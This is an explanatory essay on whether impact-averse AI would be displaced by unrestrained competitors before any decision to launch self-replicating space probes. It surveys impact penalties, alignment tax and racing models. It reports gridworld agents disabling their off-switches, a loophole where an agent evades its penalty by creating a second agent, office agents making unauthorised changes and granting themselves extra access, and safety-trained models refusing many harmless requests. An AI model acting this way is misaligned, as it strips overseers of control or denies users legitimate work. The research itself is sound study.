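# Would impact-averse AI systems be displaced by unrestrained rivals before anyone decides to launch into space?

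## What is an impact-averse AI, and why might it lose a race into space?

An impact-averse AI has an objective or training that penalises large or irreversible changes to the world beyond its task. Researchers also call such a system "low-impact" or "restrained". The idea comes from AI safety research and addresses an old worry that a powerful machine could do harm by pursuing a simple goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI with the goal of making paperclips. A weak one would improve a production line, but a very powerful one could take control of the Earth's resources and start colonising other planets, as a naive version of the goal would require.

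The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone) and to keep adding them as the AI becomes more capable. The low-impact approach tries to avoid the need for such a list. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates it with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. If its task were to paint every car pink, it would avoid using self-replicating nanomachines that kept replicating after the last car was painted.

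Self-replicating space probes would have about as large an impact as anyone has imagined. Such a probe would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the material there, and send the copies on. Once the first probes have left, it is practically impossible to recall them. An AI that avoids large and irreversible changes should therefore decide against launching them. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes" as a rule that a low-impact AI might work out for itself.

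But an AI's refusal to launch probes matters only if the AI still has a say when the launch decision is made. Until then, it may have to compete with unrestrained rivals, which are other AIs, or people using AIs, that have no penalty on impact. If restrained systems lose most of their share of resources and decisions to these rivals, they have been displaced, and their reluctance to send out probes no longer protects anything.

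### The impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is the total score the AI tries to maximize. The task reward u measures how well it does its job. R measures how much its actions change the world compared with a baseline, such as the world in which it does nothing. The number μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task reward, and the product μR is the impact penalty.

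The task reward has a ceiling, and the AI should be able to get close to that ceiling without much difficulty. Otherwise it could always accept a larger penalty in exchange for a still larger reward. The penalty has no such ceiling in the general scheme. (One candidate for R in the same paper is a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. In that case μ has to be large enough to outweigh the most that u can offer.)

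To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an AI has the task of mapping the planets around other stars, u runs from 0 for no map to 1 for a perfect one, and μ is 0.01. The AI could send out self-replicating probes, which would eventually visit every star within reach. It could build a large telescope in orbit around the Sun, which would miss the faintest planets. Or it could do nothing.

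| Option | Task reward u | Impact R | Penalty μR | Total U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch probes | 0.99 | 500 | 5.00 | −4.01 |
| Build the telescope | 0.90 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The launch has a higher task reward than the telescope, 0.99 to 0.90. With the penalty included, the AI builds the telescope, and the launch scores lower than doing nothing.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on whether u has a ceiling. Suppose u is one point for each planet on the map, without limit, and that the probes would find a hundred billion planets and the telescope ten thousand. The launch then scores a hundred billion minus five, so the penalty has practically no effect on the choice.

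The AI's choice also depends on μ. In the table's example, the AI prefers the launch to the telescope if μ is below about 0.00018, and it does nothing if μ is above 0.45. The range between is wide only because of the invented numbers, and a designer with a real system would not know where it lay. The designer could start with a very high μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. They also suspect that some tasks have no safe setting, since the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, add that designers might leave the safe range without noticing, because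 the AI could foresee long-term effects that they could not.

### Baselines and measures

The baseline is hard to choose. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. A simpler baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, but the world changes by itself, which gives the AI a reason to stop those changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, simulated a sushi restaurant in which such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted fixes this but creates another problem. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because in the baseline the vase breaks. A third version compares each action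 with doing nothing at that moment, so every change counts once and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. The choice also matters when there are competitors, because a rival's launch may already be part of the world in which the AI does nothing.

The other half of the problem is measuring the distance from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest tracking millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could remake the world without disturbing some of them. The two best-known later measures are based on abilities instead.

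Attainable utility preservation comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks a set of goals that are not the AI's task and that may even be random. For each one, the AI estimates how well it could do at that goal if it took a certain action, and how well it could do if it took none. The penalty is the sum of the differences, whether up or down. In symbols, the AI's score for taking action a in situation s is

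r(s, a) − λ × [ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

where r is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the AI could go on to collect if goal i were its goal. The factor λ does the job of μ, and the division keeps the penalty on a sensible scale whatever units the goals come in.

Penalising an AI for becoming more able, and not only for losing abilities, is meant to discourage it from evading shutdown. An AI that hides from the people who want to switch it off keeps its ability to pursue nearly any goal, which is a gain compared with being off. If only losses were penalised, it could hide without penalty.

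Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, does count losses alone. It goes through every state that the world could be in and checks how easily the agent could still bring that state about:

d = (1/N) × Σ max( reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x), 0 )

N is the number of possible states. reach(y, x) lies between 0 and 1, and in the usual version it shrinks with the number of steps needed to get from y to x. If the agent can reach a state more easily than before, the "max" sets that state's term to zero. The agent then receives its task reward minus β times d, where β is another weight. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent crossing a room to walk around a vase, because the detour loses little reward, and an agent making an omelette to break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

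The difference between the two measures matters as soon as an AI starts to grow. Suppose an AI could score 10 on each of three side goals if it did nothing. It then builds a fleet of factories, which raises the first two scores to 15 but uses up a rare mineral, lowering the third to 6. Attainable utility preservation counts all three changes, giving a penalty of 5 + 5 + 4 = 14, or about 0.47 after division by the original total of 30. Counting only losses gives 4, or about 0.13. Both measures penalize the AI for the options it closes off, but only attainable utility preservation also penalizes it for getting stronger. Naiff and Goel consider it a benefit that attainable utility preservation discourages an AI from amassing power or improving itself, but this is a handicap against a rival that does both.

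A launch should score badly on either measure. It would greatly extend what the AI could do, and it would make it permanently impossible to return to a galaxy without probes. But both measures refer to the agent's own abilities, and Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that an agent can escape a penalty on gains by creating a second agent to do the forbidden work. (A penalty on losses does not fail in the same way.) A self-replicating probe with its own controller fits the description of a second agent fairly well. If this loophole cut R for the launch in the table from 500 to 5, the launch would score 0.94 against the telescope's 0.88, and the AI would launch.

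According to Arbital, an AI with a badly chosen impact penalty might spread across the galaxies to keep everything in them as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. An impact penalty therefore has to be well chosen to reliably prevent a launch.

### How far the idea has come

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from toy worlds. Turner and colleagues tested their agents on small grids, where the agent had to reach a goal without, for instance, pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. As few as five random side goals were enough to make the agent cautious, even though those goals contained no information about crates. One version of the agent still disabled its own off-switch, because a comparison over a single step gave too little weight to a shutdown two steps away. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished the task.

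More recent work builds the same idea into larger designs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five scores in order of priority: deference to humans, a working off-switch, truthfulness, low impact, and a bounded task reward. The low-impact score is a form of attainable utility preservation for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The scores are weighted so that no success at the task can outweigh a failure on a higher-priority score, and Nayebi proves that this holds in a simplified one-round game between an AI and a human with an off-switch.

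*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers working on language-model agents, the kind now in wide use, have asked about side effects and reversibility mostly when evaluating finished systems. An impact-averse AI capable of weighing an interstellar launch is still hypothetical, so the argument about its prospects has to rely on what the impact penalty implies and on how competition works elsewhere.

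### The displacement argument

The case for expecting displacement has five premises.

1. Restraint costs something. A system with an impact penalty achieves less, or achieves it more slowly, than the same system without one.
2. Backers or growth reward those who do not pay. A backer is a company, state, investor or customer that supplies an AI system with money, computing power or authority.
3. Early leads last.
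4. Restrained agents cannot copy their rivals' methods and stay restrained.
5. Restrained agents cannot coordinate, with one another or with their rivals, well enough to keep restraint in place.

If all five premises hold, unrestrained systems and their backers will have most of the resources by the time anyone can launch, and they will decide whether to do so. The first two premises explain why impact-averse systems would fall behind, the third explains why the gap would persist, and the last two rule out the obvious ways of closing it.

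Few people who work on impact measures would deny the first premise outright. In a 2019 newsletter passage reproduced in the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Rohin Shah wrote that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful all at once. Shah expected a strong tradeoff between the first two aims and the third. Naiff and Goel argue that an AI that overestimates its impact is safer than one that underestimates it, but that the excess caution adds to the alignment tax, which is the extra expense or the loss of speed or capability that comes from making an AI safe rather than merely effective.

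*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured, on a small scale, how penalising harm affects an agent's helpfulness. Language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among those requests from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about errors further down the line seemed to let agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them, so part of the drop may come from ignorance rather than restraint, and better feedback might reduce it. A seven-point drop in a test of office favours is weak evidence about decades of industrial growth.

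Armstrong and Levinstein also offer ways to get large results out of restrained systems. In one example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim it. The designers therefore use two AIs, each of which cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each expects to change nothing, since the laser would miss with only one coordinate, but the two coordinates together let the laser deflect the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other, so it is a poor model for running an economy.

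The second premise contains two mechanisms, either of which could operate without the other. Backers might choose unrestrained systems because they do more for the money. But even if every backer preferred restraint, an unrestrained system that reinvests what it earns could still outgrow the rest. The second mechanism is especially a problem for an AI under attainable utility preservation, because growth is one of the things that method penalizes.

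Jordan Stone's forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes a detailed case for the third premise. Stone expects a contest for control first of the Earth, then of the Solar System and then of the galaxy, with a chance at each stage for one actor to decide the outcome. The second stage depends on a Dyson swarm, which is many solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Because collectors supply the power to make more collectors, a short head start could become a very large lead. Stone therefore sees a strong first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that comes from acting earlier rather than from being better. A commenter on the essay agreed that a year's lead would be decisive, but replied that this is why nobody with the technology would let a rival have one. The reply offers little reassurance about restrained systems, since they are the most likely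 to wait.

The fourth premise conflicts with what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can gain influence as well as any rival by copying the rival's methods. An AI that cared only about the final use of resources could gather them just as a paperclip-maker would, then use them for something better. But an impact penalty also penalizes gathering them. The definition of impact aversion therefore gives the premise some support, though how much depends on the measure of impact, since relative reachability leaves much growth unpenalized.

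The technical literature on impact measures has less to offer on coordination, and one of its proposed fixes may make coordination harder. Armstrong and Levinstein note that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one did. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. Such an AI may have little reason to make or keep a bargain with the others.

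### Where selection can act

Selection, meaning any process that leaves some kinds of AI with more influence than others, can act at three points before the first probe launches.

Competition can work against impact-averse AI when people decide which systems to build. If developers drop the impact penalty because buyers dislike the results, there may never be an important restrained system, for reasons unrelated to space. Competition can also work against impact-averse AI when existing systems grow at different rates, on Earth or around the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives most weight to these two settings and considers it a failure of civilisation if the contest is still undecided at the interstellar stage. If that is right, whoever has already won will usually make the launch decision.

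Selection can also act at a third point, the launch itself, where restraint could fail even if it had survived the first two. Restrained systems would have to lose most of their share of resources to be displaced, but a rival may need only a small share to launch. If restrained systems held nine tenths of all resources and one rival with the remaining tenth could build a probe, that rival would decide whether probes went out, unless somebody stopped it.

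The premises matter to different degrees at each point, and each has its own evidence, so it is best to consider them one at a time. We start with the premise that restraint puts an AI at a disadvantage, because the other four matter only if it is true.

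## What does restraint cost an AI that has to compete?

An impact-averse AI turns down some actions that would help with its task, and its developers spend time and computing power on making it do so. The lost performance and the extra development work are both part of the alignment tax, the added burden of making an AI safe rather than merely effective. *Alignment Tax*, a glossary entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system, to a tax so high that making a system safe removes all its performance.

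*Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, treats the "alignment tax" as the cost of insisting on aligned systems. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to that talk. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written a 2017 Arbital page called *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI about as versatile as a person.) EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes two responses, which are to get people to pay the tax or to reduce it by developing algorithms that are easier to align.

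*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Leike worked on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions, and guessed that it had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The extra training had taken about nine months, though by 2022 OpenAI could do the same in three. Lost performance can be measured by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If a safe model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unsafe one, it needs twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a rival. An AI used for alignment research doesn't have to compete for such customers, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable.

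In a race, delay can matter as much as quality. According to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, training advanced AIs to have human values would be fairly cheap and would hardly weaken them, but it would probably take longer to get working than other methods. A safe system could therefore be as good as its rivals but arrive later.

### The cost of aiming and the cost of the values themselves

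Most research on the alignment tax is about the difficulty of getting an AI to do what its designers intend. It may be harder, for example, to point an AI at something good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks, which would put developers who insist on the good goal at a disadvantage. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this from a disadvantage that could remain even if both goals were equally easy to instill, because it comes from the content of the AI's values. His example is an AI with deontological constraints (rules against certain acts whatever the benefit), which has fewer options than a rival without them.

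An impact penalty has two drawbacks. First, designers have to choose a baseline, a measure of impact and a weight for the penalty, then check that the AI's idea of a large impact matches their own. Research could reduce this work. Second, even an AI with a perfectly working penalty passes up useful actions because they would change the world too much. No engineering can remove this second drawback entirely, because passing up such actions is the purpose of the penalty.

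Better engineering could make an impact penalty limit an AI's growth either less or more. A crude measure of impact penalises changes that nobody minds, so a more precise one would give the AI more freedom. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has worried that with random side goals, a real-world measure would mostly register heat and the positions of air molecules. But closing loopholes, such as the one that lets an agent hand forbidden work to a second agent, would prevent some of the growth those loopholes allow.

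### What an impact penalty makes expensive

Money, energy and computing power help with almost any task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, proves a version of this claim by showing that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. Researchers usually cite such results as a warning about unrestrained AI, but the results also imply that an AI that may not gather power would do worse at most tasks, because it would have to depart from the best plan.

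Turner's thesis lists the ability to run on thousands of machines at once among the advantages an AI would have over a human brain. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an AI for every copy it controls, because each one adds to what the AI can do. Relative reachability penalizes copying only if the copies use up something irreplaceable.

Irreversible construction carries a large penalty under either measure. To build a Dyson swarm, an AI would probably have to take apart asteroids or a planet, and it could not easily put them back together. A restrained AI might look for reversible ways to build, but a rival could use the quickest method.

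Uncertainty can put a restrained AI at a further disadvantage. Almost every action has large effects that nobody can foresee, since a small delay today can change who meets whom and which children are born. If a penalty counted all such effects, no action would have a low impact, so Naiff and Goel argue for counting only those that the AI can predict. They also suggest a cautious rule for cases where people disagree about what counts as impact. If person A measures the impact of an act as d_A and person B as d_B, the AI uses the larger of the two. Each additional person can then raise the measured impact but never lower it, which can leave the AI with fewer acceptable actions than a rival that doesn't have to consult anyone.

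Inaction is not always a safe baseline either. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car approaching a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Attainable utility preservation penalises any change in ability compared with inaction, so it would penalise steering round the bend, which leaves the car able to do far more than if it had crashed. An AI running a power station or a fleet of solar collectors would constantly face the same problem.

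### Gained power and lost options

How much an AI is penalized for growing depends mostly on whether the penalty counts gains. Under attainable utility preservation, an AI that loses every ability it had has changed by 100% of the original total, so the penalty for losses is at most λ, the weight that its designers chose. Gains can be many times the original total, so the penalty for them can be many times λ. Relative reachability averages losses that are each at most 1, so its penalty can never exceed its own weight, β.

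This example uses mostly invented numbers. Suppose that completing the task earns 1 point and that λ and β are both 0.67, which was the default for λ in the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues. Suppose also that an AI's score on every side goal is proportional to its existing industrial capacity. Under attainable utility preservation, the penalty is then 0.67 for doubling its capacity and 1.34 for doubling it twice, which is more than the task earns. If the AI split each doubling into seventy steps of 1%, the penalty per doubling would fall to about 0.47. The total penalty would then be less than 1 point for two doublings but more than 1 point for three.

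If an AI under relative reachability makes 2% of all possible states unreachable each time it doubles its capacity, ten doublings give it a penalty of about 0.13 and 1,024 times its original capacity. An unrestrained rival would have grown as much with no penalty, but that difference is small compared with the gap between either of them and an AI that has to stop after two doublings.

A loss-only penalty can be much stricter than one would expect from the 2% figure. Turner has objected that relative reachability would assign the maximum impact to an AI rotating a distant shell of the universe that it could never reach again, because the AI could no longer reach any state with the shell in its old position. Taking apart a planet might count for nearly as much. But the penalty could not exceed β. If β is above 1 in this example, the AI never starts anything so drastic. If β is 0.67, it may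 decide that the project is worth the penalty, and further expansion then adds almost nothing to it.

The penalty on gains also has a loophole, because it can be small when the AI could make the same gains later. To estimate how well an AI could do at a side goal after doing nothing, the simplest version of attainable utility preservation assumes that the AI does nothing for one step and then pursues that goal as well as it can. If it could build a factory just as well tomorrow, building today gains it only one day's output, so the penalty is small. This loophole let one version of the agent disable its off-switch, and Turner and colleagues dealt with it by comparing longer periods of inaction. The longer comparison accounts for opportunities that disappear while the AI waits, but taking an opportunity to expand that stays open would still incur only a small penalty.

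If a rival will claim an asteroid tomorrow, an AI that waits will lose it, so claiming it today counts as a large gain over waiting and incurs a high penalty. An AI under this kind of penalty would therefore be most reluctant to expand when its rivals were expanding fastest.

### Turner's reasons for pessimism

Alexander Turner, who led the development of attainable utility preservation, once spent five minutes listing reasons to expect little from impact measures. The list included some objections that Turner didn't hold but a sensible critic might raise.

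An AI with an impact penalty needs extra computing power because it has to keep track of side goals as well as its task. The penalty also takes time to implement, and training takes longer if developers start with a very cautious setting and loosen it gradually. Competition and social pressure encourage people to cut corners on safety, and people are most likely to drop the measures that slow them down.

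Turner also worried that it might be much harder to get low-impact agents to do anything worthwhile. A good impact measure might work only for powerful agents, since an agent that predicts the world worse than a human does could overlook the effects that matter. And if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, Turner wrote, everything would depend on nobody loosening the penalty too far or discarding it, because the first person to do so "ends the game".

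Most of the researchers who replied added other reasons. Abram Demski disliked giving people a slider marked "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other and hoping they would leave it near "safety". Demski would prefer a method that improves both together, so that departing from it would obviously make things worse. Wei Dai thought a penalty designed to rule out only catastrophes would not make an AI safe for ordinary work such as inventing a better widget. People could then justify using such an AI only to reduce risks to humanity's survival, which would leave it with a small share of the economy.

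Christiano objected that he did not expect the situation in which low impact is the right aim, where everyone has agreed not to transform the world and wants to avoid doing so by accident. As AI changed the world faster and faster, people would want its help negotiating agreements and reforming institutions, and it is unclear what a low-impact version of that help would be.

Krakovna expected a strong tradeoff between safety and capability if impact measures could not tell important effects from unimportant ones, because they would then penalize harmless actions too. Krakovna thought the most informative next step was to test the measures on something more complicated than small grids.

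The objection that impact penalties take too much computing power applies less to some methods than to others. Relative reachability compares every possible state with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. Attainable utility preservation needs one set of estimates for each side goal, and a few goals may be enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether a penalty makes an agent useless.

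### Experiments with impact penalties

In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues tested agents on five small grids. An agent had up to 20 moves to earn 1 point, usually by reaching a goal. The experimenters secretly deducted 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. Each agent with the standard settings had 30 random side goals.

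The full version of attainable utility preservation, which penalises gains as well as losses, achieved the best possible result on all five grids. On four of them it also received the full task reward despite its restraint. On the off-switch grid, the agent could reach the goal only by first disabling the switch, and the best result was to accept shutdown and receive no reward. Relative reachability and a version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only losses both disabled the switch. The penalty on gains led the full version to accept shutdown and so lose its entire reward.

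The agents with λ above 1 never finished their tasks because of a small design detail: reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent could then do nothing for its side goals, which counted as losing 100% of its abilities, so success was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to a harder setting called SafeLife, which has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the small grids. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The experimenters measure how much it disturbs patterns of green cells, which do not affect its reward.

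The experiment compared an agent under attainable utility preservation with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The restrained agent had one side goal, which came from a network trained on the agent's random exploration.

| Task | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent | Side effects compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | Slightly higher | 28% |
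| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

On three of the four tasks, the restrained agent earned at least as much reward as the unpenalised one. On the other task it earned less and took longer, averaging about 780 steps per episode compared with 472. Preparation slowed training only modestly. On the easiest task, the agent spent the first 1.1 million of its 5 million training steps learning about its side goal before the penalty applied, but it caught up with the unpenalised agent by step 2.5 million.

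The results depended on both the weight and the type of penalty. With a moderate weight, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects, but with a heavy enough weight it stopped moving. A naive penalty on any difference from the starting state worked tolerably when little else was changing, but when yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

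Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty raised the agent's reward for the task by acting as a hint during training, which helped the agent find good behaviour sooner. SafeLife's creators had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, and Turner and colleagues accept that this may be true of optimal agents. An agent that already does its task as well as possible cannot do it better by adding a second aim. The gain in SafeLife therefore depended on the unpenalised agent having learned its task imperfectly. It should shrink as AIs get better at their tasks, so it is a poor guide to competition between very capable systems.

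### Overreach in language-model agents

More recent experiments test AI agents that use email, calendars and other software. Nobody trained these agents with an impact penalty, but researchers have measured how often they change things without permission.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two emails with the same subject. In another, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and there is a related internal ticket that the agent has no permission to edit. A program checked every change an agent made against a list of permitted changes. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%.

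The models differed widely in restraint but much less in success, and there is no sign that the more careful ones finished fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and overstepped in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached it in 87.6% and overstepped in 23.9%. The five models that overstepped most often had an average success rate of 88.6%, compared with 89.6% for the other six. These rates count ambiguous tasks, where the agent should stop and ask, as successes because they have no goal to fail.

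Adding restraint to a given model substantially lowered its success rate. On 115 of the tasks, the experimenters told three models to ask for confirmation before making changes. This cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points. Requiring a preview of each change lowered the success rate less, but clearly reduced overstepping in only one of the three models. The benchmark does not simulate a full conversation with the user, so some tasks may have failed only because nobody answered the model's questions. In an office, a user might answer a minute later, but an AI that had to wait for human approval before each step of a large construction project would lose more time.

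These results suggest that restraint reduces an AI's performance only a little when it comes from understanding what the user wants, but a lot when it is imposed on an agent that lacks this understanding. An impact penalty is closer to the second case, because its designers want it to work even if the AI is wrong about what people value.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives some idea of what agents gain by being unrestrained. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long computer tasks and found that they often did harm along the way. One agent filled a computer's storage to keep going, which risked crashing the system. When agents got stuck, they tended to give themselves more access than they were supposed to have instead of asking for help. An impact-averse agent could not use these shortcuts, although *OSWorld 2.0* does not measure how many tasks the agents would have failed without them.

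### Capability lost to safety training

A larger body of work measures how training a model to refuse harmful requests affects its abilities. This is a different kind of restraint, but researchers can compare the same model before and after the training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusals. In one set of examples the model refused almost at once, and in the other it reasoned at length first. They then tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Training on the short refusals reduced harmful answers to a set of dangerous questions from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy on the reasoning tests by about half, to below its level before the model was trained to reason. Training on the long refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points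 but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

How much performance a model loses to safety training seems to depend on how well the safety examples suit it. Huang and colleagues also trained a DeepSeek model on the long refusals, which a larger model in the same family had generated. It lost only 1 point on the science test, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as an inevitable loss and reported that the methods for reducing it still left a slight loss. Researchers have kept trying to reduce it, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, such as using shorter reasoning in the safety examples, or freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while training the rest.

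Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, come close to eliminating the loss. At each training step they work out one adjustment that would make the model safer, s, and one that would make it better at reasoning, r. Both are long lists of numbers, with one number for each adjustable part of the model. If the two adjustments conflict, which means that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with

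s′ = s − (s·r ÷ |r|²) r

This removes the part of s that works directly against r and keeps the rest. If there is no conflict, s stays as it is. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, but the results are good:

| Experiment | Average capability before | Average capability after |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, long refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
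| Sun and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The two groups used different tests, so only the changes are comparable. In the same experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93 out of 100. A 671-billion-parameter version lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

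Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The original model refused 4.67% of them, the safety-trained model refused 47.67%, and a version with extra training to correct this refused 22.33%. A customer with a legitimate request would notice these refusals, even if the model was as good at mathematics as before. An impact-averse AI could easily have a similar fault and refuse harmless projects.

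Safety training that aligns a model with its users' wishes can make it more competitive. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The original model was awkward to use because it continued a text instead of trying to help. The comparison does not include the effect of refusing legitimate requests, which Leike counts as a possible further alignment tax. An impact-averse AI's restraint may appeal less to its users, since it mostly protects other people.

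### Why space is a harder case

The SafeLife agent can do the same things on its last move as on its first. It cannot build a second agent, buy a faster computer or carry its reward over to the next task. The language models in these tests answer a question or finish an office task and then start afresh. A penalty for gaining power has little to act on in such settings. It did act in the off-switch grid, where it also reduced performance the most. For systems that could industrialise the Solar System, most of the work would be growth. A finding that restraint reduces the reward on a task by 2% is therefore weak evidence about how it would affect their growth rate.

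How much safety training handicaps a model is also a weak guide to how much an impact penalty would. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon affects a model only when somebody asks, while an impact penalty applies to every action, including those nobody would call harmful. For example, an unrestrained AI could treat mining an asteroid as an ordinary business decision, but a restrained one would be penalized for making a large, irreversible change.

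None of these experiments included a rival either, so no other agent could take what the restrained agents left. A more informative experiment would put agents with and without an impact penalty into the same simulated economy, let them reinvest what they earned, and measure how much each kind owned at the end. It could also vary the penalty, since, judging by the arithmetic, an agent penalised only for lost options would probably do far better than one penalised for gaining power.

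Even that experiment might understate how much restraint would handicap an AI. Turner reports in his thesis that attainable utility preservation has low overhead in SafeLife, but also states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents an AI from seeking power. Researchers have so far measured the overhead only of restraint that is weaker than what would be needed to keep a very capable AI from launching probes.

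## Would companies, buyers and states keep backing restrained systems?

People will decide which AIs to build long before AIs could compete for asteroids. Developers choose whether to train a model with an impact penalty, customers whether to pay for it, and governments what to fund or forbid. If they kept preferring unrestrained systems, impact-averse AI could disappear decades before anyone could build an interstellar probe.

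### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects developers' caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum M, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

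A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when M is larger. Skipping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, which can change who wins almost any race if M is 0.5 but few races if M is 20.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 1. The stronger team can win with a safety level of 0.3. Its score is then 0.6, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions, and that would make a disaster certain. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, its score would be 0.4, and the weaker team would win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, because it prefers a 20% chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The stronger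 team therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70%.

In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in this example would raise the safety level to 0.6 and cut the chance of a disaster to 40%.

If the stronger team insisted on complete safety, its score would be −0.1, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of a disaster would then fall from 70% to about 30%, because the winner would not need to reduce safety as much. In this model, a restrained developer can lower the risk of disaster even if a rival displaces it.

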